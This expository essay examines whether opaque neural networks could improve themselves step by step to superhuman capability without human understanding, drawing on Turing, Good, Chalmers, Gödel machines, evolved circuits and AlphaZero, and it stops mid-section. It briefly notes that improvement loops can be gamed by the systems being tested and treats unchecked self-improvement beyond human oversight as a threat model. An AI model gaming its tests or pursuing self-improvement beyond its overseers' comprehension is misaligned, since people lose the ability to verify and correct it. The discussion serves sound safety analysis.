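# Whether opaque AI systems could improve themselves step by step to superhuman capability without anyone understanding how

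## The argument and the terms it needs

The strongest AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, programs that engineers train on examples instead of writing out rule by rule. Their builders can measure how well they perform but cannot explain in much detail how they do it. These systems now also write code, run experiments and help to train other AI systems. AI might therefore go on improving AI by trying small changes and keeping the ones that score better, until the result outperforms the best humans, without anyone needing to know why the changes worked. The parts of this idea go back to 1950.

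Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for the wider idea that AI improves AI, with each gain also making the system better at finding further gains. For decades it was a topic for futurists and a few philosophers. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, reports that AI companies are now starting to pursue it, and that specialists who met to discuss it in October 2026 had quite different things in mind. So it helps to set out the argument one claim at a time.

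### The five premises

1. The strongest AI systems of today are opaque to the people who make them.
2. People can improve an opaque system by trying changes and keeping those that score better on a test.
3. AI can do the proposing and the testing.
4. The gains accumulate, and they help to find further gains.
5. Nobody stops the process for lack of comprehension.

Therefore superhuman capability could arrive without comprehension.

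An opaque system is one whose performance people can measure but whose inner workings nobody can explain well enough to predict its behaviour from them. Comprehension means understanding a system or a change well enough to say why it works and predict where it will fail, not just knowing that it scores well. An improvement loop is the cycle at the centre of the argument, in which someone or something proposes a change, tests it, keeps or drops it, and starts again from the result.

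Superhuman capability is performance above the best humans. A program can have it in one domain, as chess programs do, but this argument's conclusion concerns nearly all cognitive work. Other writers define the threshold differently. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind require a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. A system could satisfy the argument's conclusion and still fall far short of the DeepMind standard.

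Premises 1 and 2 describe the present, so evidence can settle them now. Premise 3 is partly fact. Conitzer, working as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did so without further guidance. When he asked it to improve the small model, it tried and evaluated a range of changes, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the system that made it. This single informal trial shows that AI can carry out the steps, but not whether it can supply the ideas needed to make a successor more capable than itself.

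Premise 4 contains two claims. The first, that gains accumulate, is already documented. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's progress in algorithmic efficiency (the amount of computing needed to reach a given score) to many incremental changes, with breakthroughs playing a smaller part. The second, that the gains will keep making further gains easier to find for long enough to matter, is a forecast. Premise 5 is also a forecast, about companies, governments and whoever approves the next training run.

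Since the conclusion claims only that something could happen, the forecasts need only be plausible together. The list also has a gap, because premise 1 is about today's systems and the conclusion is about their distant successors. AI that gets better at research might also get better at explaining neural networks, or might turn to designs that people can follow. The argument works only if capability stays ahead of explanation at every step, and the opacity of present systems does not establish that.

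### Training, weights and scaffolds

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. Text, an image or a game position goes in as a list of numbers. The program multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and puts each sum through a simple function (a common one replaces negative values with zero). The results become the input to the next layer, which has its own weights. The last layer produces the answer, which in a language model is a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next.

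The weights start as random numbers, and a training program adjusts them, rather than a person setting them by hand. The program feeds in a batch of examples, compares the outputs with the right answers, and computes one number for the size of the error. It then uses calculus to find which way a tiny change to each weight would shrink the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It repeats this with further batches for an enormous number of rounds. For a language model, the right answer is at first the word that came next in some text. In later stages, developers use a reward instead, which scores the model's outputs, and the training program makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

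In a very small network, anyone can understand the weights. A spam filter might have one layer and three inputs: how often a message contains "free", how often it contains "prize", and whether the sender is in the address book. If the weights are 2, 3 and −10, the two words count towards spam and a known sender counts heavily against it. It is also clear that a fraudster could get past the filter by writing from a friend's hijacked account. In a network with a hundred layers, the inputs to the fiftieth layer are the outputs of the forty-ninth, and those have no names. Each output depends on billions of weights, each weight contributes to many different outputs, and the file doesn't record what any weight is for.

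An AI system can be opaque in this sense even when nothing about it is secret. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI's full algorithmic description, its code, is available in a way that a brain's is not. Anyone who has the weights can run the network to see what it does with a given input, but they cannot tell in advance, by inspecting the weights, which inputs will go wrong. Interpretability, the research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal activity, has accounted for some pieces of behaviour but has not made such predictions possible. Conitzer recalls a remark in Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* that researchers were only beginning to analyse even the simplest decision-making systems, and he doubts that they understand them much better in 2026. He adds that over the past two years leading models have shown new kinds of safety failure that he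 is not sure anyone clearly anticipated. This is one researcher's impression, but such surprises would be expected if premise 1 is true.

Over a limited range, engineers can use scaling laws to forecast quite accurately how a model's performance improves with more computing power. But a scaling law is a curve fitted to past results. It estimates the next model's average performance well but doesn't explain it, so it does not count as comprehension.

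A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. To get an agent that edits files or runs experiments, developers build a scaffold around it, made of ordinary program code, prompts and tools. People can read a scaffold line by line, but they may still not understand how a change to it affects the model. An engineer can read a sentence added to a prompt, see the score rise, and still not know why the model does better with it or when it will stop doing so. An improvement loop can also change the training data or the learning algorithm that produces the weights, and there too people may be able to read the change without understanding its effect.

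### Four meanings of "without comprehension"

People can agree on all of this and still talk past each other, because "nobody understands how" may mean at least four things.

In this argument, "without anyone understanding how" has to mean that no individual or group understands the whole system. The weaker reading, that no single person understands all of it, is also loosely true of an airliner. But for every part of an airliner, some engineer knows why it works and roughly when it will break, and together the engineers' knowledge covers the whole aircraft. No team has that kind of knowledge of a large neural network.

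"Without anyone understanding how" may mean that no human understands a given step. A researcher can know exactly what changed and see from a test score that it helped, but not know why it helped or whether it would help a larger model. A few such changes to the training recipe are enough to leave people unable to predict what the training will produce.

"Without anyone understanding how" may mean that the AI doing the improving does not understand itself. This is true of a program that shuffles settings at random, but it will not be true of every system. Conitzer imagines AI that thinks in terms so foreign that asking humans for feedback would be like asking a dog whether the household should move to Japan or to Turkey. Such an AI might understand a great deal, while humans would understand as little as ever. The statistician I. J. Good (1962) suggested a more transparent arrangement, in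 which builders would educate a machine, teach it "its own construction" and then ask it to design a larger one. This presupposes that the builders know the construction themselves.

If "without anyone understanding how" means that nobody understands anything relevant, the claim is false, because engineers know how training works, what the hardware does and how scores tend to change with computing power.

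The argument needs only the claims that humans do not understand the whole system and do not understand particular steps in its improvement. A list of everything researchers do know about neural networks would refute the more extreme claim that humans understand nothing about them, but not this argument. A proof that an AI must understand its own code to improve it would not refute the argument either, because it would not help people understand what the AI had done.

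### Turing, Good and Chalmers

The first two premises already appear in Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing estimated that writing an adult mind by hand might take sixty programmers fifty years, and proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it instead. He did not expect the first child machine to be a good one, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another and compare. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment replacing natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, partly because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that fixes it. Such understanding speeds up the procedure but is not required for it.

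Turing added that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", while still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour. With ordinary computation, he noted, the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. In the 1950 passage, a human does the trying and the judging. A year later, Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would before long "outstrip our feeble powers", a remark that Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) collects with other early statements.

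Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, took the step from machines that learn to machines that design machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any man, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention man need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers quotes the passage without this condition, as does Yampolskiy (2015) in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. The condition is the part of the passage most directly relevant to comprehension, since in Good's happy case the machine explains to people something they could not work out alone.

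Good gives mixed answers about whether builders need to understand what they build. He begins by stating that designing an ultraintelligent machine requires a better understanding of the brain, of thought, or both. Yet he expects the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" whose behaviour his own theory will only partly explain. He allows that its designers may not need a detailed theory of meaning, because a network with well-chosen parameters will largely take care of that, and he expects them to choose the parameters by successive approximation, using both theory and experiment. He declines to guess at the principles of the later machines that machines will design.

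Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with explicit steps. To get from human-level AI to something better, he relies on what he calls an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it does not make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain in software has a similar limit, because a more faithful copy is no smarter than the original. He thinks machine learning is extendible, because once it has produced human-level AI, people can improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process. He also notes that the designers of a learned system control its final state only indirectly, through the starting point, the algorithm and the course of training.

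That definition doesn't require anyone to know why the method works, so it suits the argument about opaque systems well. But it does assume that improvement is easy, so Chalmers's argument depends entirely on whether the method that first reaches human level will be extendible. The method might stall at that level. Chalmers considers the possibility that humans are at a local maximum, a point from which no small change is an improvement, but finds it unlikely because an intelligent system can vary in so many ways.

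Beyond that point Chalmers needs a stronger assumption, the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He restates it without the contested word "intelligence". G is some capacity, such as programming skill, and G′ is the highest level of G that a system can build into another. If humans can build a system with more G than their own, and G′ rises at least in proportion to G from then on, every generation multiplies G by at least the same factor δ, which is greater than 1. After *n* generations, G is at least δⁿ times its starting value. If δ is 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. If the gains instead shrink from 10 percent to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain levels off at about 21 percent. Chalmers regards diminishing returns of this kind as perhaps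 the most serious structural obstacle.

An explosion in G would lead to superhuman capability across nearly all cognitive work only if scientific judgment, planning and other abilities rose with it, and Chalmers calls the extent of such correlations an open question. His conclusion also holds only "absent defeaters", which include disasters, lack of resources, and people or machines deciding against taking the next step. He thought such a decision was the most likely defeater, so premise 5 was the weak point of the older argument as well.

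### What the "self" is in self-improvement

The word "self" suggests a program that edits its own code. Yampolskiy pointed out that after enough rounds of editing, new code will have replaced most of the original, and it is unclear what the "self" was. He suggested speaking of a system that creates a different system, one better at achieving the same goals. He classed the work of human-AI teams as "indirect" recursive improvement, but did not consider it self-improvement proper because the human scientists stay the same.

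In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Eric Drexler describes AI improvement as a research process spread over many people and many specialised tools. The tools take over routine work, and researchers use the time saved to build better tools. None of the tools has to be general or contain a model of itself, and Drexler thinks the picture of a single self-rewriting program was wrong from the start. For example, researchers used to derive the calculus that training requires by hand for each family of models. The software library Theano and its successors automated this work, which made new kinds of models easier to try. Better methods of choosing training settings now also often make this search at least ten times more efficient than naively trying every combination.

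Genewein and colleagues describe the loop similarly. AI speeds up AI research, which makes it possible to run more AI systems that are faster and perhaps more capable, and these speed up the research further. One channel is AI that prepares training data for the next generation of models, which they think is plausibly happening already. Self-improvement in this broad sense is a loop that improves an AI, its tools or its successor, with that AI doing much of the proposing and testing. It comes in degrees. People in Conitzer's discussion group asked whether the term still applies when humans perform some of the steps, which seems to him to be the case today, or when humans only supply hardware and approve proposals.

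Premise 5 is harder to grant for a spread-out process than for a program alone with its own code, because people are present throughout, and any of them might ask why a change works and hold it up until someone has an answer. Their presence does not mean that any of them can see the whole process, though. Drexler sees no need for the process to become one black box, because open arrangements of tools that people can steer offer equal practical value at lower risk. That is a fair reply to anyone who fears a single wilful machine, but it does less to address opacity. Many of the tools are themselves neural networks, and a clear diagram of how they connect does not make the inside of each one easier to understand.

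## How a change can be found and kept without knowing why it works

The rule in premise 2 is to keep any change that scores better on a test. A stricter rule would accept a change only after a person or program had proved that it helps.

### Keeping a change because of a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out proof-based improvement in mathematical detail. A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with one part that interacts with the outside world, by any ordinary method the programmer chooses, and another that searches for proofs. The programmer also supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code and the possible environments, and that define the utility function, a formula for success such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its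 life.

The searcher runs programs that write proofs, looking for a theorem that switching to a particular new program now would bring more utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the machine switches to the new program, which may replace everything, including the searcher. Leaving the code alone means continuing to search, so the comparison already includes any better rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine cannot get stuck at a local maximum if its axioms are consistent.

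Some of these proofs would be easy. If a change makes part of the searcher run twice as fast, it will save more time than it takes to install, and the machine can prove this without working out its expected reward. Proofs would be harder for anything like a modern neural network, because nobody has axioms that describe the people who will use a chatbot, or a formula for good software. Schmidhuber answers doubts about formal proof in an uncertain world by adding the axioms of probability theory. These let the machine reason about a set of possible environments, but somebody still has to describe the set. The machine would then have to prove how a change acts through billions of weights to affect the network's behaviour, which nobody can do for an opaque system.

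The search could also take impossibly long. Schmidhuber's example of a starting searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs. A program of *n* instructions, each chosen from a set of *K*, gets a share proportional to 1/*K*ⁿ. For 100 instructions from a set of 50, that is about 1 in 10¹⁷⁰. The machine might eventually prove that a faster searcher would be better, but it would have to use the slow one to find that proof.

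Logic also limits what the machine can prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to pass over some real improvements because it can't prove them. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) adds Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. Schmidhuber had already replied that Rice's theorem concerns infinite domains, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. He is right that the theorem doesn't rule out proofs in particular cases, but the practical obstacles are still serious. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had found a feasible implementation until capable agents based on language models arrived. Even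 then, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaced the proof with experimental evidence.

People would not necessarily have understood a Gödel machine anyway. A computer can mechanically check a proof of ten million lines that no person could follow. Such a proof would guarantee that a rewrite of the machine's code is useful as long as the axioms are true. It would not help people understand why the rewrite is useful, or show what happens where the axioms are false. Developers who use tests instead of proofs therefore give up a guarantee, but the proofs would not have ensured human understanding either.

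### Keeping a change because of a score

Test-based improvement puts a measurement where the theorem was. In its simplest form it takes five lines:

1. Record the current system's score on a test.
2. Propose a change, and make a copy of the system that includes it.
3. Run the copy on the same test.
4. If the copy scores higher, make it the current system. If not, delete it.
5. Go back to line 2.

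Line 4 requires no understanding of why a change works, because it only compares two numbers. Whoever proposed the change at line 2 may have had an excellent reason, a wrong theory, or no reason at all, and line 4 keeps the change in each case if the score goes up. Somebody does have to understand what the test should measure, but that is knowledge about the goal, not about how the system reaches it.

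A test also covers only the time it runs, whereas a proof can cover a machine's whole future. Schmidhuber points out that if the goal is reward over a lifetime, fully testing even one program would use up that lifetime. Before the Gödel machine, he used a test-based method called the success-story algorithm, which partly gets around this problem by judging changes late. The learner keeps modifying itself, and from time to time the algorithm undoes any modification that has not led to a lasting rise in the rate of reward. This lets a change get credit for later changes it made possible.

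The number of trials such a loop needs depends on how often the proposed changes are useful. If each useful change adds 1 percent to performance and the gains compound, doubling performance takes about 70 kept changes, since 1.01⁷⁰ is just over 2. Finding 70 useful changes takes 3,500 trials on average if 2 percent of proposals are useful, and 700 if 10 percent are. Useful changes may get scarcer as the system improves, so the table also shows what happens if the success rate halves with each doubling of performance.

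| Success rate of proposals | Trials for first doubling | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, constant | 3,500 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 10,500 |
| 2%, then halving | 3,500 | 7,000 | 14,000 | 24,500 |
| 10%, constant | 700 | 700 | 700 | 2,100 |
| 10%, then halving | 700 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 4,900 |

This reasoning assumes a perfect test, one that passes every useful change and rejects every useless one, but real tests are noisy and systems can game them. The reasoning also leaves out how long each trial takes. At five seconds each, 3,500 trials take about five hours. If each trial takes a day and they run one after another, 3,500 take more than nine years and 700 take a little under two.

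A better proposer saves a great deal of work, but improvements still become scarce. In the halving case, the proposer that starts at 10 percent falls to 2 percent after a little more than two doublings. The next doubling then takes it as many trials as the first one took the weaker proposer.

The two success rates stand for blind and informed proposals. A blind proposer picks changes at random, while an informed one uses what it has learned about which changes tend to work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions an earlier method, Evolution through Large Models, in which language models trained on code served as "intelligent mutation operators". Such a model has processed many programs, so its edits are more likely than random ones to run and do something sensible.

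A proposal can be informed even if nobody understands why it works. When training becomes unstable, an engineer may lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) because that has worked before. This is often the right change, even if the engineer has no idea why this particular network needed it. An AI proposer might be in the same position, or it might understand its change when people cannot, but line 4 is the same in both cases.

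### Evolution, a circuit and gradient descent

Natural selection runs this kind of loop without anyone proposing changes. Copying errors in DNA supply the changes, and survival and reproduction test them. The results include the human brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this sort of achievement "competence without comprehension". *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* retells a comparison from his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. A termite colony's castle can look uncannily like Antoni Gaudí's basilica in Barcelona, but Gaudí planned his building in advance, and no termite planned the castle. The article objects that Dennett credits human designers with the foresight he denies to nature. That objection concerns how much human designers plan, so it doesn't affect the termite example.

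Evolution produced general intelligence, which proves that a search without comprehension can do so. It is much weaker evidence of how much time and resources such a search needs. Life on Earth took more than three billion years and an enormous number of organisms to produce general intelligence. Selection also favoured reproduction, which intelligence only sometimes helps, so a search aimed directly at intelligence might be far quicker. But observers exist only where the search has succeeded, so they can't infer from its success here how often it fails.

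In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) describes an experiment he ran at the University of Sussex on a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can reset. He wanted a block of 10 by 10 cells to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Many people thought this was impossible. The circuit had no clock or outside components to time the tones with, and a signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, while a cycle of the tones lasts about 100,000 times longer.

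A string of 1,800 bits described the whole block. A desktop computer generated 50 random strings and loaded each onto the real chip. For each string, it played ten half-second bursts of the two tones and scored how far the chip's average output for one tone differed from its average output for the other. The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 by choosing parent strings, with a preference for high scores, combining some of them, and adding an average of 2.7 random mutations per string.

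The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one was more or less copying its input to its output. By generation 1,100, it handled the lower tone almost perfectly, and at around generation 4,100 the last stray pulses disappeared. Thompson let the process run to generation 5,000, which took about 250,000 tests over two to three weeks. He spent that time on a different project.

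Thompson tried to find out how the circuit worked only afterwards. He used a program that froze cells at a constant value and checked whether performance suffered, and found that 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, so according to the chip's wiring diagram they could not have affected it. Yet freezing one of them severely degraded the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that such cells might act through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not determine which. Davidson's *Creatures from primordial silicone*, a press article about a Thompson circuit that distinguished the spoken words "go" and "stop", also reports that Thompson did not know how that circuit worked.

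Without an explanation of how the circuit worked, the only way to learn whether the same 1,800 bits would work on a second chip, or on a hot day, was to try them. This is a practical drawback of keeping a design only because it scores well. The experiment also shows that a blind search can find designs human engineers would never consider, since digital designers deliberately avoid the physical effects this circuit seems to have used. It is a very small example, though. Performance on the task was easy to measure exactly, the test took five seconds, and Thompson's circuit had only 1,800 bits, while a large neural network has billions of weights.

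Gradient descent, the way training programs usually adjust a network's weights, is the closest precedent because it already produces the opaque systems in question. It differs from the five lines above in that it adopts each adjustment without testing it first. It calculates which way to adjust every weight to reduce the error, using roughly as much computation as a few runs of the network. Finding the same directions by trial and error would mean nudging the weights one at a time, which takes a billion runs for a billion weights. But the calculation gives only the direction in which the error falls, and does not explain what the network does differently afterwards.

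Gradient descent also needs a measure of error, or a stand-in for one, that changes smoothly with the weights. It adjusts only the weights, while researchers choose the network's design, the training data and the objective, largely by trial and error. Under premise 3, AI would take over those choices.

### How the search can get stuck

A loop that accepts only immediate improvements can get stuck at a local maximum, also called a local optimum, even if something much better exists further away. This happened to Thompson with the simplest version of his scoring formula. Useless circuits that merely connected the input to the output earned a small positive score and became what he calls "an inescapable local optimum", so he adjusted two constants to make them score zero. His earlier experiments had failed with a test that recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold. Thompson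 explains that evolution needs a route of very small improvements, which a pass-or-fail test cannot reward. He had to understand the search to fix both problems, but he did not have to understand the circuit.

Changes that help only in combination cause a related problem. If changes A and B each lower performance by 1 percent alone but raise it by 5 percent together, the loop tries them one at a time and deletes both. It could test pairs instead, but 1,000 possible changes make 499,500 pairs. A Gödel machine would not have this difficulty if it could find the proofs, so getting stuck in local optima is a drawback of using tests.

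Older attempts at self-improving programs stalled. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes a dictum, fairly popular among AI researchers, that dismissed the idea of a machine improving itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy". The dictum rested on decades of disappointing results. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko, which came closest to the kind of learning people wanted, appeared to work well at first and then stopped making progress. Genetic programming, which evolves computer code much as Thompson evolved a circuit, also stopped improving after a point. Yampolskiy gives the example of a compiler that rewrites other programs to make them faster. When run on its own code, it might gain 20 percent the first time, 3 percent the second, and nothing after a few more rounds.

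*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents the general argument that self-improvement would stall, called an "intelligence fizzle", as one of several positions in the debate. According to this argument, most search spaces are exponentially large and the easy finds run out quickly, so an amount of work *w* brings a gain of only log(*w*). If the system puts that gain back into the work, the next result is log(*w* + log(*w*)). With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first result is 6.908 and the second is 6.915. The third is the same as the second to three decimal places.

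Hall replies that evolution faces the same problem. It searches, builds a structure, and then has a larger space to search, so by this reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, Hall infers that some way of organising a search must keep narrowing it as complexity grows, but admits that much about it remains to be learned. Yudkowsky uses the fossil record to argue against such a stall. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as one might expect if each advance were exponentially harder than the last. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Both replies count against the claim that every such search must stall early, but they give no reason to expect that a particular search with a particular budget will not.

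A true local optimum has to be a dead end in every way the system can vary, and Chalmers points out that an intelligent system can vary in a great many ways. An informed proposer can also suggest A and B together if there is some reason to expect them to work together. Another remedy is for the loop to keep the losing versions instead of deleting them at line 4. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes systems that store many versions in an archive and branch off from any of them, so that the search follows several paths in parallel. In the example, the version with change A stays in the archive although it scores 1 percent lower, and a later proposal can add B to it.

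The survey also covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses which version to develop further using what Zhang and colleagues describe as an estimate of how well that version's descendants will do in the long term. Like the success-story algorithm, it rewards changes for what they lead to. Keeping an archive and judging versions by their lineage both make the search less likely to get stuck, and neither requires anyone to know why A and B work together. However, an archive of 100 versions gives the loop 100 places to start from, and trials spent on the weaker ones often produce no improvement.

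### Whether a system has to read its own design

Another objection comes from an older view of self-improvement. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky developed the idea of a "seed AI", a program that understands its own source code and rewrites it to become a better programmer, then repeats the process. Neural networks seemed poorly suited to this because their weights are unlabelled, which leaves the system little it can read. Zhang and colleagues add that a language model's weights are orders of magnitude larger than its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. They also find no established evidence that deployed models can access or control their own weights.

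This is a fair description of the weights, but an AI can improve a system without editing them one by one. Human researchers, who cannot read the weights either, have improved neural networks for years by changing what surrounds the weights and using gradient descent to find new ones when a change requires them. An AI can propose the same kinds of changes, most of which are ordinary code and text. Zhang and colleagues sort existing self-improving systems by whether they modify prompts, stored memories and skills, weights, or scaffold code. Even GENOME, their example of a system that modifies weights, applies evolutionary operators to a compact set of add-on weights without needing to know what the weights mean.

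The part of the seed-AI objection that still holds concerns the time and computing power each trial takes. A seed AI would edit its code and run the new version straight away, but a change to the training recipe can't be tested until a model has been trained with it. For a large model, that takes a lot of time and computing power. Developers can try changes on small models first, though a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. So the loop can work on neural networks, but many of its trials are slow and expensive, which makes the trial counts in the table matter much more than they would for a program that rewrites itself in seconds.

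Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that self-improvement degenerates below a certain threshold of self-reference. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that machines below a critical level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build equally or more complex ones. His design for a self-reproducing machine has a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates the blueprint, and a controller that runs the other two. The blueprint describes all three parts. The controller has the copier duplicate the blueprint and the constructor build a new machine from one copy. It then attaches the other copy to the new machine, which can reproduce in the same way.

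Zhang and colleagues propose a counterpart for self-improvement. Their program contains a description of itself, uses it to simulate its own operation for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified successor. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs can exist. Zhang and colleagues call this ability to self-simulate introspection, and they conjecture that, in their formal model, only a system that starts out with it can sustain recursive self-modification. Informally, they expect systems that start without it to accumulate errors and level off or decline.

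They prove only that a finite, self-contained program that can deliberately turn itself into any other program must contain a complete description of itself and the means to interpret it. This result concerns unlimited self-modification, and a system might improve a great deal without being able to turn itself into every possible program. They present no new data, and they describe their view that today's language models fall short of the threshold as an architectural assessment, not a consequence of Kleene's theorem. They do not claim that a system above the threshold would improve steadily, since that also depends on how it evaluates and modifies itself.

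Most of the evidence Zhang and colleagues review comes from loops that stop working. When language models criticise and revise their own answers, the gains level off after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the revisions often make the answers worse. This fits the conjecture, but it also fits the simpler explanation that models' assessments of their own work are unreliable. A loop that scores answers by running code or checking a calculation does not rely on those assessments. Zhang and colleagues count the need for such external tests as a limitation, which is reasonable if the question is whether a system could keep improving entirely by itself. But an AI company can provide the tests, the training code and the stored copies, so the argument about opaque systems does not require the system to be self-contained.

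Von Neumann's machine also shows that a system can contain a description of itself without understanding it. Its copier duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it. Zhang and colleagues themselves explain that reproduction with random errors in the blueprint is enough to start Darwinian evolution, which can produce more sophisticated machines even though no part of any machine understands the blueprint. If their conjecture is nevertheless right about AI, a system will need a working model of itself to keep improving without outside help. The AI might then understand itself fairly well, while the people who built it still could not explain what it does.

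## Board games, where such a process has reached superhuman play

Programs that play Go and chess are the clearest example of an improvement loop that has overtaken the best humans. In chess, computers had already done so without such a loop. Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of positions and judging them by features that programmers and strong players had written by hand. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, explains that no scientist could find rules of thumb that worked for Go, so programs had to learn the game. AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, learned partly from the games of human experts, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. A year later, its successor AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games.

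### How self-play makes a program stronger

AlphaGo Zero learned by self-play, which means that the program plays both sides of every game and trains on what happened. DeepMind then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in a program called AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop that starts from random weights and repeats these steps:

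1. The network takes in a position. It gives every possible move a probability and forecasts the result as a number *v* between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win).
2. A search program looks ahead from the position in 800 simulations. Each simulation favours moves that the network rates highly, that led to good positions in earlier simulations, or that the search has rarely tried.
3. The program plays a move, usually one that took up many of the simulations. It does the same for the other side until the game ends.
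4. The rules of the game determine the result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move towards the search's choices and its forecasts move towards the actual results.
6. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. The search tries A first but finds that it loses material a few moves later. By the end, the search has run 160 simulations on A, 600 on B and 40 on C, so the network's new training target for this position is 20, 75 and 5 percent. After training, the network is more likely to suggest B immediately, here and in similar positions, and the search can use its 800 simulations to look for something better.

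Training reduces (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*, plus a small penalty for large weights. Here *p* is the network's probability for a move, and π is the share of the search's simulations spent on that move. If the network forecast *v* = 0.3 and the side to move won (*z* = 1), the first term is 0.49. With the probabilities above and natural logarithms, the second term is 1.12, and it would fall to 0.69 if the network's probabilities matched the search's shares exactly.

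AlphaGo Zero also had a test like line 4 of the five-line loop. After each round of training, the new player faced the best earlier one and replaced it only if it won more than 55 percent of their games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest weights, yet it beat AlphaGo Zero, so the results of its training games were enough to keep it improving.

None of the six steps requires anyone to know what the network has learned about Go, or why B is better than A.

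### Training times and match results

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. By then, it had found advanced strategies that no human player had discovered, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017).

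AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess in nine hours and 24 million games of shogi in twelve. These times were short because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. One such chip would have needed about five years for the chess games alone.

AlphaZero's 2017 match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, lasted only 100 games, with one minute per move. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a longer match at tournament speed, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won 91.2 percent of its games against Elmo, the shogi program that had won the 2017 computer championship, and 61 percent against AlphaGo Zero. Training this version for Go took 13 days. Independent training runs reached similar strength, so the result did not depend on one lucky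 start.

The chess match set AlphaZero, an opaque program, against Stockfish, whose rules for judging positions had largely been written by people. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions per second and AlphaZero about 60,000, yet AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. The programs ran on different hardware, so the comparison is not exact, but AlphaZero clearly didn't win by examining more positions.

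Superhuman chess does not require an opaque system, as Stockfish shows, but AlphaZero is opaque and can be stronger, which gives developers a reason to accept such a system. In Go, developers had no strong handwritten program to choose instead.

### What grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero

Anyone can study AlphaZero's moves, and chess players soon noticed some of its habits, such as pushing pawns at the edges of the board. It had also rediscovered the most common human openings. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked inside the network for knowledge that humans did not already have.

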